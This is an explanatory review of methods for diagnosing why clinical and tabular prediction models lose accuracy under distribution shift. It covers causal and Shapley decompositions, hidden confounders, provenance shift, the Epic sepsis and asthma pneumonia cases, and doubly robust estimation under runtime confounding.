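An outcome or covariate term still leaves many variables to investigate. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a drop among them using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph breaks the data into mechanisms. Each mechanism is the distribution of one variable (or group of variables) given its direct causes, for example the distribution of vital signs given a patient's age.

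The researchers then calculate how the loss would change if some mechanisms switched from their source version to their target version and the rest stayed the same. A mechanism's effect depends on which others have already switched, so they average it over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint gain among players. In the young-and-old example, changing the mix adds 0.06 to the loss if it happens first and 0.09 if it happens second, so the Shapley value for covariate shift is 0.075. Changing the outcomes adds 0.02 if it happens first and 0.05 if it happens second, so the value for outcome shift is 0.035.

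The explanation for a change in loss depends on the causal graph, because the same data can fit different graphs. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input and one outcome. If the input causes the outcome and the average input rises, the shift in the input accounts for the whole change in loss. If the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and the disease becomes more common, the shift in the outcome accounts for the whole change. The change in loss is identical in both cases, and the data alone generally cannot show which variable causes the other.

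Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model on data from four hospitals in the US Midwest, removing some older patients to create a known shift, and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, of which the method attributed 0.0108, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data closed 36.6% of the performance gap. The method therefore identified the shift that the researchers had introduced, but the true causes of the other 70% of the gap are unknown.

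*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the approach to models that outline lesions in brain scans. It separates the effect of a different scanner from that of radiologists who label the images differently.

Zhang's method needs a reliable causal graph of all the variables, which few hospitals or lenders have, and it assumes that every relevant variable is in the data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need the graph. It builds on the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which researchers have long used to study gaps in income and health. Oaxaca–Blinder assumes that the average loss is a linear function of the inputs. Each variable then contributes to the covariate term through the change in its mean, and to the outcome term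 through the change in its coefficient.

The newer method drops the linear assumption. It scores each variable by how well a shift in that variable alone would reproduce the way the loss changed from one group of people to another. Because variables can act together, the method again uses Shapley values to divide the credit among them.

They tried the method on a model from a San Francisco hospital that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. The model's accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, and the drop was mainly due to covariate shift. Nearly every input had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages would not have narrowed down which inputs were responsible. The method highlighted two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians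 found this plausible because substance use is a major cause of heart failure at the hospital, and more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported past or current use.

### SHIFT: who is affected, and through which variables?

An average can hide a large loss in one group. In the young-and-old example, outcome shift lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points for old people and not at all for young people, but the two-way split gives only the average drop of 5 points. The 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues introduces SHIFT, a pair of statistical tests for finding badly affected groups and then the variables behind the drop.

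The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup size that matters and the largest acceptable loss of performance. SHIFT then tests, separately for covariate shift and outcome shift, whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than the acceptable amount. It uses one part of the data to find the subgroup that seems most affected and the rest to test that subgroup, so that the search does not produce false alarms.

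If a test finds such a subgroup, a second test examines each variable, or each group of related variables. It starts from the hypothesis that a shift in those variables alone explains the loss in every subgroup. SHIFT flags the variables for which the data do not contradict this hypothesis. The analyst does not need a causal graph. In a small dataset, a flag is weak evidence because the test may lack the power to rule a variable out.

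The subgroup tests can also miss real shifts. In simulations with 8,000 source records and 8,000 target records, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to a subgroup 56% of the time, and a similar covariate shift 94% of the time. For the best of the older tests in the comparison, the rates were 26% and 46%.

Singh and colleagues then used SHIFT on two real datasets. The first involved a readmission model trained at an academic hospital and applied to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of previous emergency visits as the leading explanation for both covariate shift and outcome shift. When one variable explains both, its meaning may have changed. The researchers checked how each hospital had extracted its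 data and found that the two hospitals had counted these visits differently. After the researchers corrected the count, the test no longer detected a significant loss from covariate shift in any subgroup.

The second dataset came from the US census. The researchers trained a model to predict who has public health insurance in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data. SHIFT found both kinds of shift and flagged demographic variables as an explanation for each. Based on this result, the researchers updated the model only for the affected people and variables, and compared this update with retraining the model for everyone.

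| Model | AUROC for everyone in Louisiana | AUROC in the group that full retraining harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 | Not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 0.730 | 0.418 |
| Updated where SHIFT found a problem | 0.748 | 0.664 |

The targeted update did best, but the evidence is not strong. The 95% intervals for the two updated models overlap in both columns, and in the harmed group they are wide (0.246 to 0.592 and 0.468 to 0.836).

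The diagnosis can depend heavily on the method, even for the same two states. In the 2024 paper, Singh and colleagues attributed a fall in accuracy from 84% to 66% mainly to outcome shift, and found annual income to be by far the most important variable. SHIFT identified demographics instead. The 2024 method could not have identified sex, age or race, because the paper treated them as baseline variables, which the method cannot score. The two papers also trained different models. The variables a method identifies are therefore best treated as possible causes to investigate.

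### Which kind of shift is more common?

Much machine-learning research on changed populations concentrates on covariate shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE to check whether this focus suits tabular data, the rows and columns in which most institutions keep their records. They studied 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of them, outcome shift accounted for more than half the drop. (The paper's introduction puts the share of drops due primarily to outcome shift at 80%.)

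They examined seven cases in detail, including one in which they created a covariate shift on purpose:

| Prediction task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to outcome shift | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
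| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (created shift) | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how much of the variation in models' accuracy in the target is explained by their accuracy in the source, based on 22 algorithms run with 200 settings each. Models that did well in the source usually did well in the target too when covariate shift dominated. This relationship was much weaker when outcome shift dominated, so a developer who picked the most accurate model in the source could easily have picked a poor one for the target.

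Liu and colleagues suspect that outcome shift is common in tabular data because such data omit important variables, such as local economic conditions. Images and text usually contain most of what someone needs to label them. Results on tumour images fit this view. When Zhang and colleagues applied their Shapley method to tissue images from five hospitals, they attributed most of the loss of accuracy to covariate shift.

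Later work supports the finding, but not independently. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the same study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Outcome shift was still the most common kind, and algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also treats outcome shift as the main problem in tabular data. Its tests cover 7,650 pairs of places, but these again come from US census data.

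The finding may not apply to hospitals, or to a model used where it was trained. The original datasets came from US census and traffic records, and nearly all the comparisons were between places. In the one comparison over time, outcome shift accounted for only 13% of the drop. The San Francisco readmission model also lost accuracy mainly through covariate shift, although the researchers had applied it to patients with a particular disease. An institution therefore has to find out which kind of shift affected its own model.

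### Missing outcomes and unexplained causes

Analysts can estimate the covariate term of the two-way split as soon as a model is in use, because it requires only outcomes from the source and inputs from the target. The outcome term also requires outcomes from the target, so a German employment office would have to wait 12 months to learn which jobseekers became long-term unemployed. Because of the selective labels problem, a bank can diagnose the model's errors only on the people it approved.

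Even with complete outcomes, a large outcome term does not show why P(Y|X) changed. Singh and colleagues list several possible reasons, including a real change in how an input affects the outcome, different measurement error, a different definition of the outcome, and an omitted variable that predicts the outcome. If a developer and a hospital define sepsis differently, a decomposition will count the effect of that difference as outcome shift, even if the patients and their care are the same.

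A covariate term can be just as ambiguous, because a change in the population and a change in the software that prepares the data can alter the same inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing methods do not explicitly separate the two. At the safety-net hospital, a difference in how emergency visits were counted looked like a difference between patients until the researchers examined the extraction procedure.

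## How does an unrecorded variable make a risk prediction fail in a new setting?

A risk model estimates the average risk among people with the same recorded inputs, who may differ in ways the records leave out. If an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome is more or less common among such people in a new setting, their average risk changes, even though every cause affects the outcome as it did before.

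Let U be the omitted variable, for example frailty, with u = 1 for frail patients and u = 0 for everyone else. Then:

P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X, u) · P(u|X)

P(Y|X, u) is the risk for patients with inputs X and frailty level u. P(u|X) is the proportion of patients with inputs X who have that frailty level.

Suppose nobody records frailty. Among patients with identical recorded data, 50% of the frail patients and 10% of the others die. At the source hospital 25% of these patients are frail, and at the target hospital 75% are.

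Source: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

Target: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%

The model correctly learns a 20% risk at the source and still predicts 20% at the target, where the true risk is 40%. Frailty is no more dangerous at the target, and the treatment is the same.

The error equals the difference frailty makes to the risk (40 percentage points) multiplied by the change in how common frailty is (50 percentage points), which gives 20 percentage points. A hidden variable therefore causes little error if it hardly affects the risk once the inputs are known. It also causes little error if the inputs already show who is frail, because P(u|X) is then close to 0 or 1 at both hospitals.

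### Why checking the inputs may not help

If frailty is unrelated to the recorded inputs, P(X) is the same at both hospitals, so comparing the inputs shows no difference. Once patients' outcomes are known, a decomposition would attribute the whole error to outcome shift, but it could not identify frailty as the cause. The same 40% risk would arise if the share of frail patients had stayed at a quarter but the death rate had risen to 85% among frail patients and 25% among the others.

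If the hidden variable also affects the model's inputs, they change as well, but the change can be misleading. Suppose that 60% of frail patients and 20% of other patients are confused on arrival, and that staff record confusion. Confusion does not itself affect survival. The share of patients who are frail again rises from 25% to 75%.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are confused | 30% | 50% |
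| Risk of death if confused | 30% | 46% |
| Risk of death if not confused | 16% | 34% |
| Average risk of death | 20% | 40% |

The average risk doubles from 20% to 40%, but an analyst who noticed the extra confusion and treated it as covariate shift would expect it to rise only to 23%.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the type of shift depends on what a hidden variable affects. If the variable affects the outcome only through the recorded inputs, a change in it produces covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the probability of the outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), does not. If it directly affects both the inputs and the outcome, a change in it can alter P(X), P(Y|X) and the overall outcome rate, P(Y), all at once.

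They found all of these changes in eight public datasets on subjects such as hospital readmission and food stamps, and concluded that hidden confounding is common. The changes fit hidden confounding but do not establish it, because a real change in how the outcome arises could also produce them. The reported sizes of the changes are also unreliable, because the measure of outcome shift is about 2 for seven of the datasets, while a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information.

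Better evidence comes from giving the models more variables, as Reddy and colleagues did. A boosted-tree model given only the clearest causes of the outcome was 11.3 percentage points less accurate in new settings than in familiar ones. With every available variable, the gap was 8.2 points, as one would expect if some of the added variables carried information about hidden ones. But for a neural network the gap hardly changed, going from 10.8 to 10.4 points.

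*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of change in simulations, where the cause was known. Changing only the distribution of a confounder shifted the inputs and lowered the classifier's accuracy, even though the rule that generated the outcome stayed the same. Changing that rule usually lowered accuracy without shifting the inputs. A model can therefore become less accurate while its inputs remain stable. A shift in the inputs is also not enough to identify a hidden confounder, because ordinary covariate shift moves them too.

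### Hidden causes, confounders and markers of origin

An omitted variable can play several roles, and each makes a prediction fail for a different reason.

| Role | Example | Why the prediction fails in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause of the outcome | Frailty raises the risk of death | Frail patients are more or less common there |
| Unobserved confounder of a past decision | Severely ill patients are more likely to get a drug and less likely to recover | The same decision now implies a different level of severity |
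| Marker of where the data came from | The abbreviations in a note reveal which clinic wrote it | The clinic's share of cases is different |

The drug example is from Barboza and colleagues. Suppose a model uses the drug as an input to predict recovery. If severe illness becomes more common, the recovery rate among treated patients can fall, even though the drug works as well as before for patients at any given severity.

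A confounder does not bias a risk prediction as long as the source and target settings are alike. If treated patients recover less often, a model that predicts a lower recovery rate for them is correct, whatever the reason.

### Provenance shift

Developers often combine records from several institutions to get more data. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that searches clinical notes from two sites for mentions of substance abuse. One site selected training notes that were likely to contain such mentions, so the model can learn to treat that site's writing habits as a sign of substance abuse. When the site starts sending its ordinary notes, the model overestimates how many mention substance abuse.

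Tan and colleagues call this provenance shift: the link between the source of a record, Z, and its label, Y, changes between training and use. For features that reveal nothing except the source, such as house style, the prediction is:

P(Y|style) = Σ_z P(Y|z) · P(z|style)

This has the same form as the frailty formula, but a different part of it changes. In the frailty example, the mix of patients changed while the risk for each kind of patient stayed the same. Here, the model still recognises each site's style equally well, but P(Y|z), the share of positive notes at each site, changes.

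The DeconDTN toolkit is software that creates provenance shifts of a chosen size by resampling real data. For two sources, it measures the link between source and label with this parameter:

log α = log [P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0)]

When the base-10 log ratio is zero, positive labels are equally common in both sources. Tan and colleagues trained their models at −0.6, a ratio of about 1 to 4. Since half of all records were positive and half came from each source, about 20% of records were positive in one source and 80% in the other. At +0.6, the two percentages swap. A model that only recognised the source and guessed the label more common there in training would be right about 80% of the time in training and about 20% after the swap.

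The researchers ran this test on three text datasets, where the tasks were to detect drug abuse in clinical notes, predict deaths from hospital records and detect hate speech online. They measured each model's accuracy in the subgroup where it did worst. With ordinary training, this accuracy averaged 0.57 after the swap (0.83 for drug abuse, 0.37 for deaths and 0.51 for hate speech). Stopping training earlier or later did not solve the problem, even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the best stopping point.

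Balancing the data by discarding training records until the label no longer depended on the source raised the average to 0.65. Fifteen more elaborate methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.62. Balancing is therefore worth trying first, but in the mortality task, accuracy in the worst subgroup was still only 0.47.

A model's accuracy on data like its training data did not predict its accuracy after the shift well. The value of log α in the test data explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. This relationship is partly a result of the design, because the test sets differed only in how they mixed the same kinds of records. Still, an institution that knows how common the outcome is in each of its sources could use it to estimate how much a shift would reduce accuracy.

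The main experiments used two sources, two labels and one direction of shift, and held the overall share of positive records constant. They also required developers to know the source of every training record. Tan and colleagues note that the shift cannot be identified mathematically if the source is completely hidden and no recorded variable stands in for it.

Methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that a model relies on can fail to reveal such a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained a model on photographs of cats and dogs after adding a watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Its AUROC was 0.92 on similar pictures, but only 0.79 when half the dogs and half the cats had the watermark. Five popular highlighting methods all marked the watermark strongly whether or not it had been informative in training, and even in models trained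 on pictures without watermarks.

### How intensive care made asthma look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk to a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate of the methods they compared, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

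The project also tried a system that predicted risk with readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually received intensive care. The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct this, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

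Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that plots how each variable affects the predicted risk. Of the 14,199 patients, 10.86% died. Asthma again appeared to be protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause: earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to these apparently protective conditions. It suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too, and that nobody noticed because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

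In the formula, intensive care is the hidden variable. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of their low scores, the share receiving intensive care would fall to zero, so using the model would itself cause the shift.

Caruana (2017) says the death rate is also low because people with asthma often seek medical help sooner. If so, part of their advantage would remain even if hospitals stopped giving them special treatment. Separating the two explanations would require data on when each patient fell ill and what care they then received.

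Whether the model needs repair depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it a good model for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. Insurers want to know what will happen under usual care, which the model predicts correctly. For treatment decisions, an expert could delete the asthma term or replace it with a positive one. Without the term, the model would still underestimate the danger of untreated asthma. The expert would have to judge how large any replacement should be, because the model's inputs do not distinguish treated from untreated patients.

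The 2015 model also predicted a lower risk for patients who had no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues think that doctors did not usually order the test for patients who looked healthy, so a missing result reflected the doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient.

### Did test orders stand in for doctors' suspicions?

The first version of Epic's sepsis model may have relied on such impressions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined its scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

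Records rarely show when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the researchers looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a given moment and counted scores of 6 or more as alerts.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
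|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure is a poor measure of prediction because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. Before the first order, only 5% of alerts were correct, so patients with an alert were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients in general.

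The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 could have happened because the model had been relying on orders that reflected doctors' suspicions. But sepsis may also be harder to predict earlier in a stay, when there is less information. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two ways. They first grouped the sepsis patients by how many orders were available. In every group, Epic's model did worse before the first sign of treatment, although the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. They also built a comparison model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits.

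| Scores included | Epic's model | Comparison model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Fall in AUROC | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The performance of a model that did not use orders therefore dropped more than half as much as that of Epic's model. If earlier timing hurt both models equally, the use of orders explains only about 0.06 of Epic's 0.15 drop. This estimate is rough because the models differed in other ways, and because nursing scores may reflect a nurse's concern, which would mean the comparison model also had some information about clinical suspicion.

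The scoring method probably also contributed. An AUROC of 0.47 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.48) is slightly worse than chance, which is odd for a model that only lacks information. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours into their stay, and their counted scores stopped even earlier. Patients who never had sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those without any of the four orders could contribute scores from the whole stay. The extra scores gave patients without sepsis more chances of a high one, which lowers the AUROC.

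Results for individual orders are also hard to interpret. The AUROC was 0.53 when the team kept only scores from before a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they kept only scores from before an order for fluids. Doctors often order blood cultures because they strongly suspect sepsis, so the difference seems to support the suspicion explanation. But only 28.5% of sepsis patients had an order for fluids, typically a few minutes after they met the criteria, so the fluids cutoff removed few scores. And in the Massachusetts study of Epic's second model, the blood culture cutoff did not lower performance.

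In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says her team suspects that some of the model's data encodes clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The evidence supports this, but does not show that clinicians' suspicion accounts for most of the drop in performance.

That clinicians' actions contain a lot of information is also clear in much larger datasets. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. They used demographics, admission details and the first day's billing charges, which show that a doctor ordered a test but not its result. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. The comparison is loose because the published model covered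 only two hospitals. Demographics and admission details alone also provided much of the predictive power. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a more direct example, in which the decision to test at an unusual hour revealed more than the test result. Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at such an hour were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

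A model that predicts risk from doctors' decisions, such as whether to order a lactate test, can fail at a hospital where doctors make those decisions differently. Suppose that sepsis develops in 30% of patients whose doctor suspects it and 2% of other patients. At a hospital where doctors suspect sepsis in 80% of the patients they test, about 24% of tested patients develop it. If another hospital tests everyone with a fever, and doctors suspect sepsis in only 20% of those tested, about 8% develop it. A model trained at the first hospital would overestimate the risk of tested patients at the second by a factor of about three, even if doctors at both were equally good at recognising sepsis.

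## How do unobserved confounders mislead estimates of who benefits from treatment?

A risk prediction can stay accurate despite an unobserved confounder as long as the setting stays the same. But the confounder biases an estimate of treatment benefit from the start, even at the hospital that supplied the records, and can make a treatment that works look harmful.

### A treatment that saves lives but looks harmful

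In a hypothetical example, a group of patients have identical recorded inputs. Half are severely ill and half mildly ill, but the records do not show which.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 50% | 50% |
| Share whom doctors treated | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of death if untreated | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of death if treated | 40% | 5% |
| Effect of treatment | −10 points | −5 points |

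The treatment helps both kinds of patient, and the true CATE for the group is the average of the two effects, −7.5 percentage points.

An analyst who doesn't know about severity can only compare treated patients with untreated ones. Because doctors favoured severe cases, 80% of the treated patients are severe, compared with 20% of the untreated. The death rates in the records are therefore:

Treated: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

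Untreated: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The treatment seems to raise the risk of death by 15 percentage points but actually lowers it by 7.5, so the estimate is off by 22.5 points.

To see where the error comes from, let u stand for severity, and let μ₁(x, u) and μ₀(x, u) be the risks with and without treatment. The true effect averages these risks over everyone with inputs x. The comparison in the records averages μ₁ over the treated patients and μ₀ over the untreated ones. Subtracting the true effect from the estimated one gives:

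Bias(x) = Σᵤ μ₁(x, u) · [P(u|T=1, x) − P(u|x)] − Σᵤ μ₀(x, u) · [P(u|T=0, x) − P(u|x)]

*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this formula. In the example, severe patients are over-represented among the treated by 30 percentage points, and severity adds 35 points to their risk, so the records overstate the risk with treatment by 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points. Severe patients are under-represented among the untreated by the same amount, and severity adds 40 points to their risk, so the records understate the risk without treatment by 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. These errors add up to the 22.5 points.

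Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, derive a shortcut for a hidden trait that half the patients have. The size of the error in the treated group's risk is:

(difference in risk) × (difference in treatment rate) / (2 × sum of treatment rates)

For the treated patients this is 35 × 0.6 / 2 = 10.5 points, as before. The error disappears if severity doesn't affect deaths or didn't affect who got treated. But even a mild preference for treating severe cases can hide a treatment's benefit. If doctors had treated 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones, 26% of both treated and untreated patients would have died, and the treatment would have seemed useless.

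Confounding can also exaggerate a benefit. If doctors had treated 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones, the records would show death rates of 12% with treatment and 42% without, an apparent benefit four times the true one. Demirel and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Better-off people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to take other precautions, so a study that measures social position poorly can overstate how well the vaccine works.

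More data does not remove confounding bias. With 1,000 patients like those in the main example, the 95% interval for the estimated effect would run from about +10 to +20 points. With 100,000, it would run from about +14.5 to +15.5, so the analyst would become more certain of the wrong answer. Coston and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a model that predicts the outcome under one decision. The bound has two parts, the ordinary estimation error and the square of the confounding bias, and only the first shrinks as the sample grows.

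The heart drug digoxin may be an example of this problem. *Digoxin Use and Adverse Outcomes in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* pooled 22 studies of more than 500,000 people with an irregular heartbeat. Those who took digoxin were more likely to die, even after the researchers adjusted for propensity scores. But doctors are more likely to prescribe digoxin to people with more advanced heart failure, and adjustment can only correct for recorded differences between patients.

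A later review, *Reconsidering Digoxin in Atrial Fibrillation*, attributes the apparent harm to confounding. Trial evidence gives this some support. According to *Digoxin Use to Control Ventricular Rate in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, a large randomised trial found no survival benefit from digoxin, and a review of 13 studies found a neutral effect on deaths. But the patients in that trial had heart failure and a normal heart rhythm, so it can't rule out harm to people with an irregular rhythm.

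### Why held-out records do not reveal the error

In the severity example, doctors chose whom to treat in the same way in the held-out records, so 33% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients die there too. A model that predicts these figures is perfectly calibrated.

A model with the correct risks would look worse. In this group, 22.5% would die if doctors treated everyone, and 30% would die if they treated nobody.

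| Model | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated | Implied effect | Average squared loss on held-out records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 33% | 18% | +15 points | 0.184 |
| Correct | 22.5% | 30% | −7.5 points | 0.197 |

A developer who picked the model with the lower loss would pick the wrong one.

An estimated treatment effect cannot be checked directly against the actual effect on each patient, Y(1) − Y(0), because no record contains the same person's outcomes both with and without treatment.

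*Causal Gaussian Processes for Robust Treatment Effect Evaluation with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model fits the records perfectly but recommends the wrong actions. A hidden variable U has mean 0 and variance 1. Past decision-makers chose the action a = −U/2, and the result, where higher is better, was Y = −a² + U². In the records, U always equals −2a, so the result is always 3a² and larger actions look better. But if someone chooses the action without regard to U, the average result is 1 − a², so the best choice is to do nothing (a = 0). At a = 2, the model predicts 12, while the true average is −3.

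To judge how large such an error might be, analysts need something beyond the records, such as a randomised trial or an assumed limit on the strength of the confounding.

### Runtime confounding

Confounding is easier to deal with if the confounder is in the training records and is unavailable only when the decision is made. Coston and colleagues call this runtime confounding. The cause may be technical, as when a child-abuse hotline's software cannot process calls in real time. It may also be legal or ethical, if past decisions depended on race but a model may not use race as an input. Or an institution may leave the confounder out to keep the model simple, as a university might if it wanted a student-support tool to use grades but not notes from meetings with advisers.

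Developers often respond by dropping such variables from the training data, which turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one. In the severity example, a model trained without severity would put the risk for untreated patients at 18% instead of 30%. Guessing severity from the remaining inputs would not help, because the guess would add no information to them. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in software that recommends products or content. The company has recorded everything that determined past recommendations, but its engineers simplify the inputs or split the system into modules, and each part then leaves out some of the confounders.

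A better approach is to use the confounder in training and then average over it. If the training records include severity, an analyst can estimate that 50% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients die without treatment. Half of all patients with these inputs are severe, so the risk for the whole group is 30%. The final model needs only the ordinary inputs. Coston and colleagues call this the plug-in approach. But any error in the estimated risks for severe and mild patients carries over into the final prediction.

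Their main proposal, the doubly robust approach, corrects for such errors. Let V be the inputs available at decision time and Z the confounders available only in training. To predict the outcome under a decision t, such as "no treatment", the developer takes three steps:

1. Using both V and Z, fit a model μ̂ of the outcome among people who received decision t, and a model ê of each person's probability of receiving it.
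2. Calculate a corrected outcome for every person: μ̂(V, Z) + [1 if the person received t, otherwise 0] / ê(V, Z) × [Y − μ̂(V, Z)].
3. Fit a final model that predicts this corrected outcome from V alone.

Suppose the outcome model estimates that 40% of severe patients die without treatment, when the truth is 50%. The plug-in approach would then estimate the group's risk as (40% + 10%) / 2 = 25%. The doubly robust approach corrects this error using the untreated severe patients, who die 10 points more often than μ̂ predicts. Only 20% of severe patients went untreated, so each of them counts five times, and the correction averaged over all severe patients is 0.2 × 5 × 10 = 10 points. This raises their estimated risk to 50% and the group's to 30%.

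The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either model is correct. If μ̂ is correct, the corrections average zero whatever ê is. If both models are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors, which is often small. In the example, if the developer also estimated the chance of going untreated as 25% instead of 20%, the correction would be 8 points instead of 10. The group's estimated risk would be 29%, still much closer to the truth than 25%.

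### Testing a model under runtime confounding

Coston and colleagues use the same idea to measure a model's error. The developer knows the outcome without treatment only for untreated patients, who are mostly mild cases. So the developer uses V and Z to estimate the model's expected squared error for each kind of patient, then averages the estimates over all patients. The developer corrects this average using the errors observed among untreated patients, weighted as before.

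Unobserved confounding can make the wrong model score better on an ordinary test. Suppose one model predicts an 18% risk without treatment and another predicts 30%, which is correct for the whole group, half of whom are severely ill. On untreated patients alone, the average squared losses are 0.148 and 0.162, so the first model scores better. If the whole group went untreated, the losses would be 0.224 and 0.210, and the second model would score better.

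The researchers compared the methods on simulated data and on more than 30,000 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline model used administrative records to predict which families would be offered services if a call worker sent the case for investigation. The runtime confounders were race and the allegations made in the call.

| Mean squared error | Confounders dropped | Plug-in | Doubly robust |
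|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, final model of the right form | 16.64 | 12.32 | 11.10 |
| Simulation, final model too simple | 35.52 | 32.09 | 31.33 |
| Hotline calls | 0.290 | 0.249 | 0.248 |

Using the confounders in training cut the error on the hotline data by about 14%. The doubly robust correction added almost nothing there, since the intervals for the two methods overlap. The correction also wasn't the best method in every simulation. With random forests, which estimated the outcomes poorly, dropping the confounders gave the lowest error when confounding was weak.

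The hotline results also depend on the new validation method, which assumes that the training records contain every confounder. If call workers also acted on something that nobody recorded, both the models and their validation would be biased.

These models predict the outcome under a single decision. To estimate a treatment effect, a developer can apply the same correction to the outcomes with and without treatment and take the difference. Ma and colleagues do this for medical chatbots. Developers may train these chatbots on laboratory results and full histories, but users only describe their symptoms. For each patient in the training data, a language model writes the kind of description the patient might give. The final model learns to predict the treatment effect from that description.

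In tests based on two hospital datasets, the error in estimated effects was 40% lower on one and 35% lower on the other than with the best text-only method. The researchers simulated the outcomes and used a language model to write the descriptions, so real patients may leave out different things.

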